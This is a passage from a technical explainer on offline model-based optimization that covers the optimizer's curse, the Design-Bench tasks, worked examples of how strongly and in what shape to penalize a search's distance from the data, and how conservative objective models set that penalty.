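# Conservatism versus improvement when designs are optimized against a regularized learned model

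## Searching for better designs with only past data

Offline model-based optimization (offline MBO) is the search for a high-scoring design using only a fixed dataset of designs and their measured scores. A design may be a protein sequence, the chemical formula of a superconductor, the limb lengths of a robot or the weights of a neural network. The score measures what the engineer wants to increase, such as fluorescence, critical temperature or running speed. "Offline" means that the engineer cannot build or test anything new until the search has returned a design or a small batch of designs. Laboratories face this situation when measurements are expensive, slow or dangerous but they have data from earlier ones.

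Model errors are easier to correct in the online form of the problem. Bayesian optimization, a standard online technique, fits a model to the measurements made so far, picks a design that looks promising or about which the model is uncertain, has it measured, and refits the model. A prediction that was too high wastes one experiment, but the new measurement corrects the model. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the offline case as a "zero-round" version of active learning, in which the learner chooses what to measure next. With no rounds of measurement, a mistaken prediction goes uncorrected until someone builds the final design.

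### The problem stated

Each design x has a true score f(x), and f is called the ground truth. The dataset holds N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ is the measured value of f(xᵢ). The task is to find the x that maximizes f(x) without querying f.

The common approach has two steps. The first fits a surrogate f̂, a model that predicts a design's score, usually a neural network. Ordinary regression chooses the network's parameters to minimize the mean squared error on the dataset:

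(1/N) Σᵢ (f̂(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

The second step treats f̂ as though it were f and climbs it. Starting from a design x₀ taken from the dataset, gradient ascent repeats the update

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η ∇f̂(xₜ), for t = 0, …, T − 1

Here ∇f̂ is the direction in which the predicted score rises fastest, η is the step size, T is the number of steps, and the last point, x_T, is the proposed design. Discrete designs such as DNA sequences have no gradient to follow, so the method first replaces the letter at each position with adjustable probabilities over the possible letters, then runs gradient ascent on those probabilities. In *Design-Bench*, Trabucco, Geng and colleagues (2022) start from the 128 best designs in the dataset and take 200 steps. Gradient ascent on an ordinary regression surrogate, with no added caution, is the baseline against which researchers compare more careful methods.

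Regression trains the surrogate to be accurate on average over designs like those in the dataset, but ascent relies on its predictions for designs unlike them. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can be accurate over most of the space and still be poor around the optimum. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error in the final result.

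### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

Suppose three designs all have a true score of 0, and the surrogate's predictions for them are unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1. If the predictions are −0.7, 0.2 and 1.3, the search picks the third design. The overestimation, meaning the prediction minus the true score when that difference is positive, is then 1.3. Over many repetitions, each design's prediction averages 0, but the largest of the three averages 0.85, a gap due entirely to choosing the largest.

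Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, in the context of business decisions. Real differences between the options weaken it, though more slowly than they first reported. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.21 when they are two units apart, replacing the 0.22 and 0.05 that resulted from an error in the original simulation. At two units apart, the decision maker picks the best option 92% of the time, so the estimated score can be too high on average even when the choice is nearly always right.

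The overestimate grows with the number of candidates. If every true score is 0, the largest of 10 independent predictions averages about 1.5, the largest of 100 about 2.5, and the largest of 1,000 about 3.2. A continuous design space contains far more than 1,000 points. These figures do not apply directly to it, because neighbouring designs share much of their prediction error, but searching more designs still increases the overestimate.

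Gradient ascent also exploits the surrogate's errors more directly than choosing from a list does. If the surrogate is written as the truth plus an error, f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x), its gradient is ∇f̂ = ∇f + ∇e, so each step follows the gradient of the error as well as that of the true score. Regression keeps e small near the data but does not constrain it where there are no data, which is where its highest peaks tend to be. *Support-Proximity Augmented Diffusion Estimation for Offline Black-Box Optimization* (2026) describes optimizers as "gravitating towards adversarial regions where performance is overestimated". Kim and colleagues call the result objective hacking, after reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

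Most of the designs that such a search can reach are poor. Trabucco and colleagues drew 3,200 designs at random for several of their tasks and found that these generally scored below the best design in the dataset. They conclude that good designs occupy a thin sheet within a high-dimensional space. A surrogate trained only on designs from that sheet has had little chance to learn how poorly other designs score.

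Smith and Winkler's remedy was Bayesian. It pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, the highest estimate falls but remains the highest, so the choice doesn't change. When the noise is unequal, the ranking can change, and a design close to well-measured ones can overtake a more uncertain design with a higher raw prediction. Conservatism in offline MBO works through this kind of reordering. It includes any change to the surrogate or the search that makes designs less likely to be chosen when the data give little information about them.

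### How a search can beat its own data

Taken to its limit, that caution prevents any improvement on the designs already measured. *Functional Graphical Models* (Kuba, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) considers a surrogate that has no built-in structure and can take any value at a design outside the dataset. A fully cautious user sets all those values to minus infinity, so the maximizer is the best design in the dataset. To do better, the user needs some reason to think that measurements of one design carry information about another.

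Trabucco and colleagues offer a simple reason of this kind. Let the objective be a sum over separate parts of the design:

f(x) = f₁(x[1]) + f₂(x[2]) + … + f_K(x[K])

A dataset may contain the best setting of every part but no design that combines them all. A method that recovers the objective's separate terms can find that combination. One demonstration uses f(x, y) = −x² − y², whose maximum is 0 at the origin. Plain gradient ascent on a learned model produced designs with values well above any in the dataset.

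Suppose three designs have been measured on that function. Designs (0, 2) and (2, 0) each score −4, and (2, 2) scores −8. Going from (2, 2) to (0, 2) lowers x from 2 to 0 and gains 4 points. If the contributions of x and y add, the same change also gains 4 points when y is 0, so (0, 0) should score −4 + 4 = 0. That is its true score, and it is better than all three measured scores. This prediction requires the worst design, (2, 2), because without it there would be no way to tell what the change in x was worth.

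The reduction in data needed grows with the size of the design. There are 4⁸ = 65,536 DNA sequences of length eight, but only 32 ways of putting one of four letters at one of eight positions. If binding strength were exactly the sum of a contribution from each position, a dataset would need to cover those 32 choices well enough to separate their effects, but could omit nearly all the full sequences. Kuba and colleagues extend the argument to overlapping parts by grouping variables that interact into cliques, and writing the objective as a sum of one term per clique. A design with seven variables might have the cliques {0, 1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. The dataset must then include the best values for each clique, but they can be in different data points.

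It is less clear how many real objectives have this form. Trabucco and colleagues suggest that protein fluorescence breaks down into functions of neighbouring amino acids. *Offline Materials Optimization with CliqueFlowmer* (2026) builds in the structure by training a representation of materials as a chain of overlapping cliques and recombining the best configurations of each clique. Kim and colleagues, however, list non-additivity and epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on the others present, among the characteristic properties of real biological sequences. In the three-point example, if x = 0 and y = 0 clashed, the measurements at (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2) would not change and the predicted score at the origin would still be 0. That prediction would be wrong, and only a test of the new combination could reveal the clash.

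### Design-Bench, the common test bed

Until 2022, researchers mostly tested offline methods on tasks they chose themselves, under different rules. Design-Bench introduced eight shared tasks and a single protocol. Trabucco and colleagues assembled a full dataset for each task and, in all but one, withheld the highest-scoring designs from the methods being tested. Designs better than the visible ones are therefore certain to exist, and the withheld records help researchers judge the designs a method proposes.

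| Task | What the method designs | Score to maximize | Withheld from the method | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA sequence of 8 letters | Binding to a human transcription factor | Top 50% | Exact: lookup table |
| TF Bind 10 | DNA sequence of 10 letters | The same | Top 50%; 50,000 sequences shown | Exact: lookup table |
| ChEMBL | Molecule written as 31 tokens | A property measured in one drug assay | Top 50% | Learned: random forest |
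| NAS | Kernel sizes and activation functions of a 32-layer image classifier | Test accuracy | Top 30% | Exact: the network is trained and tested |
| Superconductor | Amounts of 86 chemical elements | Critical temperature | Top 20% | Learned: random forest |
| Ant Morphology | 60 body measurements of a four-legged robot | Running speed | Top 40% | Exact: simulator |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 56 body measurements of another four-legged robot | Reaching a fixed location | Top 40% | Exact: simulator |
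| Hopper Controller | 5,126 weights of a neural network that steers a hopping robot | Total reward in a run | Nothing | Exact: simulator |

A score is exact only for the task as posed, so a simulator gives the true score of a simulated robot, which may differ from that of a physical one. True scores for ChEMBL and Superconductor would require laboratory work on every new design, so the benchmark instead uses a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. Trabucco and colleagues trained it on the full dataset, including the designs withheld from the methods under test. On held-out data, its ranking of superconductors agreed closely with the measured ranking (a rank correlation of about 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement), but its ranking of ChEMBL molecules agreed less closely (0.71). The random forest can itself be wrong about unfamiliar designs, which is one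 of several weaknesses of the benchmark.

To put the tasks on a common scale, Design-Bench normalizes each score y:

normalized score = (y − y_min) / (y_max − y_min)

The minimum and maximum come from the full dataset, including the withheld designs. Kim and colleagues write only of the extremes "in the offline dataset", which a reader could take to mean the visible part. The best visible design has a normalized score of 0.439 on TF Bind 8, 0.400 on Superconductor and 0.884 on D'Kitty Morphology. A method that simply returned the best visible design would get these scores, so a result of 0.6 is a large improvement on the first two tasks and a failure on the third. Scores above 1 are possible where the full dataset does not contain the best possible design, and a proposal worse than every design in the full dataset scores below 0.

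Each method can propose 128 designs. Researchers score all of them with the ground truth and report two figures, averaged over eight runs in the original study. The 100th percentile is the score of the best design in the batch, and the 50th percentile is the median, which describes a typical proposal. The two can differ widely. On TF Bind 8, the gradient-ascent baseline had a 100th-percentile score of 0.977 and a median of 0.609. The 100th percentile suits a laboratory that can test 128 candidates and needs one success, because the other 127 can be bad without lowering the score. The median is more relevant to someone who can build only one design.

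The protocol also forbids using the ground truth for tuning. A developer may hold back part of the visible data to check the surrogate's fit, but may not try several settings, score the resulting designs with the ground truth and keep the best setting. This left no principled way to choose the number of steps for the gradient-ascent baseline. Trabucco and colleagues fixed it at 200 and left an offline criterion for choosing it to future work.

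### The field in 2026

In a 2026 review in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Kim and colleagues divide the methods into two groups that often overlap. Methods in the first group aim to make the surrogate reliable away from the data, for instance by smoothing it, combining several surrogates, training it to rank designs instead of predicting their scores, or penalizing high predictions at unfamiliar designs, as conservative objective models do. Methods in the second group train a generative model, such as a diffusion model, to produce designs that resemble real ones, and steer it towards high scores. Qian and colleagues add a third, more recent group, which learns from sequences of improving designs assembled from the dataset. Their September 2026 comparison covered 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks, so the 2022 benchmark is still in use.

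Kim and colleagues criticize the evidence from this work. The two DNA tasks have such small search spaces that simple gradient ascent already does very well on them, which makes it hard to tell methods apart. Learned models used as judges can be exploited. When a new method scores higher, the usual benchmarks do not show whether the gain came from a better surrogate, a better search or luck. The review considers estimating a surrogate's uncertainty an unsolved problem. It proposes applying conservative methods to language model training, where a learned reward model serves as the surrogate and can be exploited in the same way. It also observes that most papers focus on the scores of the proposed designs and less on novelty, the average distance from each proposal to the nearest design in the dataset. Scores alone do not show how far a method's designs are from its data.

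## The trade-off defined, with a worked example

Most offline methods have a setting that controls how far the search goes from the data, such as the weight on a penalty or the number of ascent steps. Suppose a researcher runs one method at many values of this setting, and each time records the proposed design's distance from the data and its true score. Plotting score against distance gives the method's frontier. The curve usually rises at first, because the search finds real improvements near the data, and falls once the surrogate's errors outweigh them. Drawing the curve requires access to the ground truth, so an engineer who has only the dataset must choose the setting without it.

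Changing a penalty's strength moves the proposed design along the frontier, while changing its shape, meaning which departures from the data it penalizes most, produces a different frontier. Comparing two methods at one setting each can't separate these effects, because the better result may come from a higher frontier or only from a better-chosen strength on a similar frontier.

### One design variable

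The following example is an illustration, simple enough to work by hand. A design is a single number x, and its true score is

f(x) = x − 0.25x²

The true score, f(x) = x − 0.25x², rises from 0 at x = 0 to a maximum of 1 at x = 2, returns to 0 at x = 4 and is negative after that. All the measured designs lie between −0.1 and 0.1. In that range the term 0.25x² never exceeds 0.0025, which a little measurement noise would hide, so regression gives a straight line, f̂(x) = x. This surrogate is accurate on the data but has no maximum.

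A penalty on distance from 0 gives the search somewhere to stop. With penalty strength λ, the search maximizes

x − (λ/2)x²

The slope of this expression is 1 − λx, which is zero at x = 1/λ, so 1/λ is the chosen design.

| Penalty strength λ | Chosen design | Predicted score | True score | Unpenalized ascent steps to the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 |
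| 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | −15 | 200 |

The last column replaces the penalty with early stopping. The surrogate's slope is 1 everywhere, so plain gradient ascent from x = 0 with step size 0.05 reaches x = 0.05T after T steps. Stopping there has the same effect as a penalty of strength 20/T. The endpoint depends on the step size as well as the number of steps, so 20 steps of 0.1 and 40 steps of 0.05 both end at x = 2.

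The best penalty strength is λ = 0.5, which equals the curvature of the true score (the rate at which its slope falls as x grows). At that strength the penalized surrogate is x − 0.25x², exactly the true function, because the penalty supplies the curvature that the surrogate could not learn from the data. For the same reason, the right strength can't be learned from the data. If the true function were x − 0.025x², measurements between −0.1 and 0.1 would look almost identical, but the best design would be x = 20, with a score of 10, and the best λ would be 0.05. Keeping λ at 0.5 would then give a score of 1.9.

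The predicted score doesn't show which setting is best either, because it keeps rising down the table, even in the rows where the true score falls sharply. At the best setting, the surrogate still predicts 2 for a design that scores 1, so a search can stop in the right place even when the surrogate overestimates badly.

### Why too little caution usually costs more

Setting λ too low lowers the true score more than setting it too high by the same factor. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the score from 1 to 0.75, while halving it to 0.25 lowers the score to 0. The score is 0.19 when λ is ten times too large and −80 when it is ten times too small. An extremely strong penalty keeps the search at x = 0, so the loss is at most the available gain of 1, whereas the loss from a weak penalty has no limit.

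An engineer who is unsure of the curvature should therefore lean towards caution. Suppose curvatures of 0.25 and 1 are equally likely. The best designs for them are x = 4 and x = 1 respectively, which average 2.5. But the design with the highest expected score is x = 1.6, which has an expected score of 0.80, compared with 0.55 for x = 2.5.

*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which the possible loss was also much larger than the possible gain. The task was to maximize an inverted version of the Branin function, a standard test function of two variables. The best design in the dataset scored −13.0 and the best that any method found scored −0.4, so the possible gain was about 12.6. When each method could propose only one design, plain gradient ascent averaged −245.1 over ten runs. Conservative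 objective models (COMs), which lower the surrogate's predictions at unfamiliar designs, averaged −3,099. The inverted Branin function never falls below about −308 within the region that the task defines, so COMs must have gone outside it. Yao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and the developers of COMs might have tuned it differently, but the result shows that a method designed to be conservative can still move much too far from the data.

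Optimizing without a penalty is less risky when more candidates can be tested. Yao and colleagues also searched for molecules with a high penalized logP, a computed score that favors molecules that dissolve better in oil than in water, are easy to synthesize and have few rings. The best molecule in the dataset scores 11.3. They ran Bayesian optimization on the surrogate, using its predictions in place of experiments. With no penalty, a single proposal averaged −52.5, but the best of 128 averaged 135.3. With their penalty, the averages were 21.3 and 122.1. The penalty gave a much better result for one proposal and a slightly worse one for 128, though results varied so much between runs that the second difference may be noise.

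A batch can also include designs from different settings as a hedge. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this idea to agents that learn from recorded data and then get limited live practice. It treats optimism and pessimism as separate objectives, builds a pool of policies that balance them differently, and chooses among those policies during the live phase. An engineer working fully offline has no live phase, but could still fill a batch of 128 with designs from several penalty strengths.

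The cap on the cost of too much caution has a condition. In the quadratic example, an infinitely cautious search stays close to the best measured design. Other penalties can lead somewhere worse. Yao and colleagues use a critic, a neural network that learns to give dataset designs higher scores than proposed ones, and maximize a weighted sum:

(1 − α) × surrogate's prediction + α × critic's score

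The search uses only the surrogate at α = 0 and only the critic at α = 1. On the Branin task, a single proposal averaged −11.0 at α = 0, improved steadily to −5.2 at α = 0.8, then fell to −99.5 at α = 1. The drop at α = 1 probably occurs because the critic favours designs typical of the dataset, which are much worse than the best one there.

Too much caution is also harmful when the search has to start from a poor design. In *ROMO*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2023) study problems in which the environment fixes some of the variables, as when an operator can adjust a phone network's software settings but not the tilt of its antennas. The best designs in the dataset may have the wrong values for the fixed variables, so the search starts from mediocre designs with the right ones. To reach a good design, it must cross regions with little data, and a strong penalty can stop it from doing so. In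 the usual setting, where the search starts from the best measured designs, Chen and colleagues expect excessive caution at worst to miss some better designs.

Chen and colleagues tested their method on the Hartmann function, which has three variables and several peaks. They fixed one variable and started from some of the lowest-scoring designs, which averaged 0.12. Plain ascent, which has no conservative term, raised the average to about 1.00. COMs did slightly better at 1.13, and the new method reached 1.82. COMs often stopped at points that were not peaks of the true function, which Chen and colleagues tentatively attribute to a penalty so strong that it created false peaks. The new method also has a conservative term, but it sets the penalty relative to a prediction informed by similar designs in the dataset. Its advantage may therefore come from a better-shaped penalty rather than a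 weaker one.

### Changing the shape of the penalty

A second variable makes the difference between strength and shape visible. Let the surrogate be x₁ + x₂ and the true score

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − 0.25x₁² + x₂ − 2.5x₂²

The data again lie near the origin and determine only the slopes. The true score has a curvature of 0.5 in x₁ and 5 in x₂.

An equal penalty, (λ/2)(x₁² + x₂²), gives x₁ = x₂ = 1/λ, so changing λ only moves the design along a diagonal line. The best score on that line is 0.36, at λ = 2.75. This λ is the average of the two curvatures, so it penalizes x₁ too strongly and x₂ too weakly. A penalty matched to each curvature, 0.25x₁² + 2.5x₂², gives the design (2, 0.2) and the highest possible score, 1.1.

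Multiplying the whole matched penalty by a constant traces its own frontier. The table compares true scores at equal straight-line distances from the origin.

| Distance from the origin | Equal penalty | Matched penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 2 | −2.67 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −16.34 | 0.02 |

The curves cross at a distance of about 0.29. At shorter distances, the equal penalty is slightly better because curvature has little effect and moving in both directions at once gains more. A benchmark that tested both penalties only at a distance of 0.2 would rank them in the wrong order for designs that move beyond the crossing.

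Early stopping doesn't solve the problem by itself. Plain ascent on x₁ + x₂ also moves along the diagonal, so the number of steps changes only the strength of the regularization. Changing the units does change its shape. If the engineer records the second variable in units √10 (about 3.2) times smaller, the same 40 steps of 0.05 lead to (2, 0.2) and the full score of 1.1. Rescaling the inputs is therefore a choice about regularization, even when it looks like routine data preparation. Trabucco and colleagues found that plain ascent performed reasonably on most Design-Bench tasks once they had scaled every continuous variable to the same spread, and that it was sensitive to this scaling. However, equal spread in the data doesn't guarantee equal curvature in the score.

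Laboratory measurements of proteins show that the frontier shifts with the choice of surrogate. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (2023), Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues trained several kinds of model on one- and two-mutation variants of GB1, a small protein that binds to antibodies. They then used eight models to design proteins with 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 mutations, producing 41 designs per model at each mutation count. Designs with 5 or 10 mutations often worked, but success fell sharply beyond that. Among designs that still bound antibodies in follow-up tests, the one with the most mutations had 20 and bound much more weakly than the natural protein.

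At the same distance from the natural protein, designs from different models performed very differently. Nearly all the 5- and 10-mutation designs from a linear model and a simple neural network bound better than the natural protein. Few of the 10-mutation designs from individual convolutional networks did, although these networks are more sophisticated. Combining 100 convolutional networks produced designs as good as those from the simple models, whether Fahlberg and colleagues used the median of the 100 predictions or the fifth percentile, a deliberately cautious estimate. Because the median worked too, averaging out the errors of individual networks was enough to raise the frontier, without any deliberate caution.

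The frontier also depends on what the engineer wants to maximize. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, used a set of 8,192 fluorescent proteins, all the combinations of two parent proteins at the 13 positions where they differ. An earlier study had measured the brightness of every one in both red and blue light. Fannjiang and colleagues fitted a model to a few hundred of them at most, then drew new designs with probability proportional to

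exp(b × predicted brightness)

At b = 0 every protein is equally likely, as in the training data, and a larger b favours proteins with higher predictions. Choosing b is equivalent to setting a KL penalty of strength 1/b. Each design has an interval built to contain its true brightness at least 90% of the time.

Predicted brightness rose with b for both colours, but the intervals widened much faster for red. Fannjiang and colleagues counted how often a design's whole interval lay above the brightness of one of the parent proteins. This became less common for red once b exceeded 2, but was still becoming more common for blue at b = 6, the largest value they tried. A reasonable value of b for blue would therefore have been too high for red, even though the proteins, model type and design procedure were the same.

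The choice of penalty strength also matters more for some objectives than for others. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied a conservative penalty on three simulated control tasks. Weights of 0.5 and 1 clearly beat 5 on two tasks in which a cheetah runs at a target speed, but the weight made little difference on a navigation task, where the frontier was flat.

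### What counts as far from the data

Euclidean (straight-line) distance is the easiest to compute. For a protein or DNA sequence, people usually count the changed letters instead. Both measures treat all changes of the same size alike, which is why the equal penalty failed in the two-variable example.

Distance can also be measured by density, so that a design is far away if the dataset contains few like it. Yao and colleagues' critic is a learned measure of this kind. In their molecule task, rarity was a good warning of surrogate error. Only 2.7% of the dataset's molecules had two or more rings, and the surrogate's typical error on those was 25.5, against 4.6 over the whole dataset. The unpenalized search proposed a molecule with two rings, which scored poorly. The penalized search proposed a long chain without rings, which scored 22.1, about twice the best score in the data.

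Disagreement between models is a third measure. Fahlberg and colleagues trained their 100 networks on the same data, varying only the random starting values. The networks agreed closely within two mutations of the natural protein and diverged steadily beyond that. Fannjiang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the shells of viruses used for gene therapy. Their intervals hardly grew as b rose from 1 to 4, but by b = 7 more than 17% of designs had an infinitely wide interval, which carries no information about the score. The average true score still increased with b, so greater uncertainty did not mean a worse result. However, at the boldest setting they sometimes had fewer than ten designs to judge by.

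Models can also make similar predictions that are all wrong. Suppose an engineer fits 100 straight lines to noisy copies of the data in the one-variable example, and their slopes vary by about 0.01. At x = 10 their predictions differ by only about 0.1, but all of them overestimate the score by about 25. Disagreement among models shows how much the data leave open within one family of models, but not whether the whole family has the wrong shape.

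A design that is far from the data but predictable is a hard case for these measures. Kuba and colleagues give the example

f(x₁, x₂) = −(x₁ − 1)² − (x₂ − 2)²

with data along a diagonal band that misses the best design, (1, 2). The band does include designs with x₁ near 1 and others with x₂ near 2. Under a density measure for whole designs, the best one is infinitely far away, so a penalty on that measure excludes it at any strength. Measuring density separately for each variable keeps the distance finite. Model disagreement depends on the models: surrogates that add a term for each variable can agree at (1, 2), while more flexible ones need not. Treating the variables separately is only safe if their effects really do add.

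Some real proteins remain predictable even with many mutations. The simple models in the GB1 experiment succeeded on designs with five times as many mutations as the proteins in their training data. *How far can you go?*, a review of extrapolation in protein design, cites an earlier study of green fluorescent protein suggesting that the pattern of scores near the natural protein carries over to more distant variants. A limit on the number of mutations would reject these predictable designs along with the unpredictable ones.

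The opposite difficulty arises when a design is close to the data but the score changes abruptly. In the D'Kitty task, Trabucco and colleagues varied the angle of the base of the robot's front right leg over a 45-degree range, keeping the rest of the original design fixed. Small changes in angle sharply lowered the score. They point to a similar problem in drug discovery, where changing a single atom can alter a molecule's properties. *How far can you go?* notes that about half of all single mutations, the smallest possible changes to a sequence, make an evolved protein worse.

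Euclidean distance does not reveal such a drop, and density may not either if similar robots are common in the dataset. Predictions from an ensemble of models will differ near the drop only if the data contain some evidence of it. Smooth models trained on designs from one side of the drop can all predict high scores on the other side too. Limiting the search to a shorter distance makes it less likely to reach a drop, but even a small allowed region can contain one.

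Caution still helped on this task. The best visible D'Kitty design has a normalized score of 0.88. When Yao and colleagues allowed one proposal, plain ascent averaged 0.57 and COMs 0.90. With 128 proposals, the figures were 0.87 and 0.95. It is unclear from these scores whether COMs avoided the abrupt drops or made smaller errors elsewhere.

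## Penalty strength

In the one-variable example, the penalty acted on the search and left the surrogate unchanged. Conservative objective models (COMs) put the penalty in the surrogate's training loss instead. Training lowers the predictions for designs that a search would reach, and the search then runs ordinary gradient ascent on the altered surrogate. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, in which a single weight, α, sets the penalty's strength.

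Training alternates between two operations. It takes designs from the dataset and runs 50 steps of gradient ascent from each on the current surrogate, which produces a set of "ascended" designs. It then adjusts the surrogate to reduce the loss

½ × mean over the data of (f̂(x) − y)² + α × (mean of f̂ over the ascended designs − mean of f̂ over the data)

The squared-error term is the ordinary regression loss. The term multiplied by α lowers predictions for designs found by gradient ascent and raises them for designs in the dataset. Without the raising part, the penalty would also lower predictions for the dataset designs.

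The final search starts from the best designs in the dataset and takes the same 50 steps, so it ends in the kind of region that training penalized. Trabucco and colleagues warn that overestimates remain if α is too small. If it is too large, the search can't leave the dataset. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, a large enough α keeps the average prediction for designs reached by gradient ascent below their average true score.

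### The effect on one prediction

The loss has a simple solution if the surrogate can take any value at each design independently of the others. Let D(x) be the density of dataset designs at x, and μ(x) the density of ascended designs there. The design x then contributes

½ D(x) (f̂(x) − y)² + α (μ(x) − D(x)) f̂(x)

Setting the derivative with respect to f̂(x) to zero gives D(x)(f̂(x) − y) + α(μ(x) − D(x)) = 0, so

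f̂(x) = y − α (μ(x)/D(x) − 1)

The change in the prediction depends on how common a design is among the ascended designs relative to the data. With α = 0.5, a design that is three times as common among the ascended designs has its prediction lowered by 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1.0. A ratio of 0.5 raises the prediction by 0.25, and a ratio of 1 leaves it alone. No prediction can rise by more than α, but there is no limit on how far one can fall. (The pseudocode in the paper omits the ½, which would halve the effect of any given α.)

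Suppose 80% of the dataset lies in region A, where designs score 0, and 20% in region B, where they score 1. Suppose also that ascent tends towards B, so that 40% of the ascended designs end in A and 60% in B. The ratio of ascended share to dataset share is then 0.5 in A and 3 in B. At α = 0.5, the prediction for A rises to 0.25 and the prediction for B falls to 0, so the surrogate ranks the worse region higher. This reversal occurs once α exceeds 0.4, even though both regions are in the dataset and regression alone would score them correctly.

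This calculation holds the ascended designs fixed. In training they move as the surrogate changes, so fewer of them would end in B once the surrogate's prediction there had fallen, and the penalty on B would weaken. This feedback makes the reversal smaller, but the penalty still pushes predictions down in any region where the search tends to end, including regions where the designs are in fact good.

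The formula also shows why one α can't suit every task. The ratio μ/D has no units, so α is measured in the units of the score. A value of 0.5 is large for a score that runs from 0 to 1 and negligible for a critical temperature in kelvins.

### Designs outside the data

The formula fails where D(x) is zero, which is where most new designs are. The squared error has no weight there, so the loss reduces to α μ(x) f̂(x), which keeps falling as the prediction falls. A completely flexible surrogate's prediction would therefore fall to minus infinity at every new design that ascent reached. Any α above zero would have this effect, so α would no longer control distance.

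A neural network's predictions at different designs share the same parameters, so lowering the prediction at a new design also lowers it at similar designs in the dataset, which increases the squared error there. Training settles where the penalty and the squared error balance, and α determines where that is. The network's smoothness therefore lets α control distance.

A straight line is the extreme case of a smooth surrogate, and the one-variable example shows what α does to it. The data are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, and the surrogate is f̂(x) = sx, where regression alone gives a slope s of 1. Each ascent takes 200 steps of size 0.05, so it moves a design by 200 × 0.05 × s = 10s and raises its prediction by 10s². The mean of x² over the data is 1/300. Treating the ascended designs as fixed within each update, training stops changing the slope when

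(1/300)(s − 1) + 10αs = 0, which gives s = 1/(1 + 3000α)

| α | Learned slope | Chosen design | Average predicted rise during ascent | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 | −15 |
| 0.0005 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 0.0013 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.003 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| 0.033 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.10 |

A larger α flattens the whole line, so the same 200 steps cover less distance. The best value, about 0.0013, is tiny because the data span so narrow a range that tilting the line barely affects the fit. If the data spread twice as far, between −0.2 and 0.2, tilting the line would add four times as much squared error. With the same α, the search would then reach x = 5, where the true score is −1.25. The right α therefore depends on the true function, the spread of the data, and the flexibility of the surrogate.

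Real networks are more flexible than a line and less flexible than a free value at every point. The theoretical analysis by Trabucco and colleagues describes the case in between. In a very wide network, each training step on the penalty lowers the prediction at a design by an amount proportional to

α × (average similarity to the ascended designs − average similarity to the dataset designs)

Two designs are similar here if a training step on one changes the prediction for the other. The penalty therefore also affects new designs that resemble the ascended ones, even if ascent never reached them. It hardly affects designs that resemble both groups equally.

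### A threshold in place of a weight

Because the best α varies so much between tasks, Trabucco and colleagues do not set it directly. They minimize the squared error subject to a constraint:

mean of f̂ over the ascended designs − mean of f̂ over the data ≤ τ

The left side is the average rise in predicted score during ascent, and τ is the largest average rise allowed. The weight α becomes a Lagrange multiplier, a number that an algorithm adjusts until the constraint holds. The algorithm raises α by 0.01 times the excess when the rise is above τ, and lowers it at the same rate when the rise is below τ. In the two-region example, the rise is 0.4 − α, so τ = 0.1 requires α = 0.3 and τ = 0 requires α = 0.4.

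They also rescale each task's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that τ is comparable across tasks. They use τ = 0.5 for all continuous tasks and τ = 2.0 for all discrete ones. The ascent steps on discrete tasks are 40 times larger, which may be why those tasks need a larger τ.

With one design variable, also rescaled, and a straight-line surrogate that fits the data perfectly, fifty steps of 0.05 would move a design 2.5 standard deviations without the constraint. Constraining the surrogate with τ = 0.5 reduces the slope to about 0.45, so the design moves 1.1 standard deviations. But the constraint applies only to the average over the dataset, so the predicted value of a design that starts on a steep part of a curved surrogate can rise by much more than τ.

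By this definition, a larger τ is a looser constraint. In the table above, increasing the allowed rise from 0.4 to 1.6 moves the chosen design from 2 to 4. Trabucco and colleagues report that a larger τ made optimization more stable within the range they tried. They varied τ on the Hopper Controller task and on UTR, which involves designing 50-letter genetic sequences that increase a gene's expression, and tracked the true score as the number of ascent steps grew. The result is surprising because a looser constraint should let the search exploit more errors, which would normally make it less stable.

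The paper doesn't explain the conflict. The experiments may have used a different definition of τ from the printed constraint, perhaps with the sign reversed. Alternatively, a small τ may have driven α so high that the penalty distorted the surrogate, as it did when it reversed the ranking of regions A and B. In that case, loosening the constraint would have corrected the distortion. Plotting the final α against τ would help decide between these explanations, because under the printed constraint α should fall as τ rises. An engineer using COMs can also check, without new measurements, whether raising τ moves the proposed designs closer to the data or further away.

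### One network for two tasks

Beckham and Pal (2023), in *Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model*, give another account of what α controls. An energy-based model turns a function into a probability distribution. Applied to the surrogate, it gives a design x the probability

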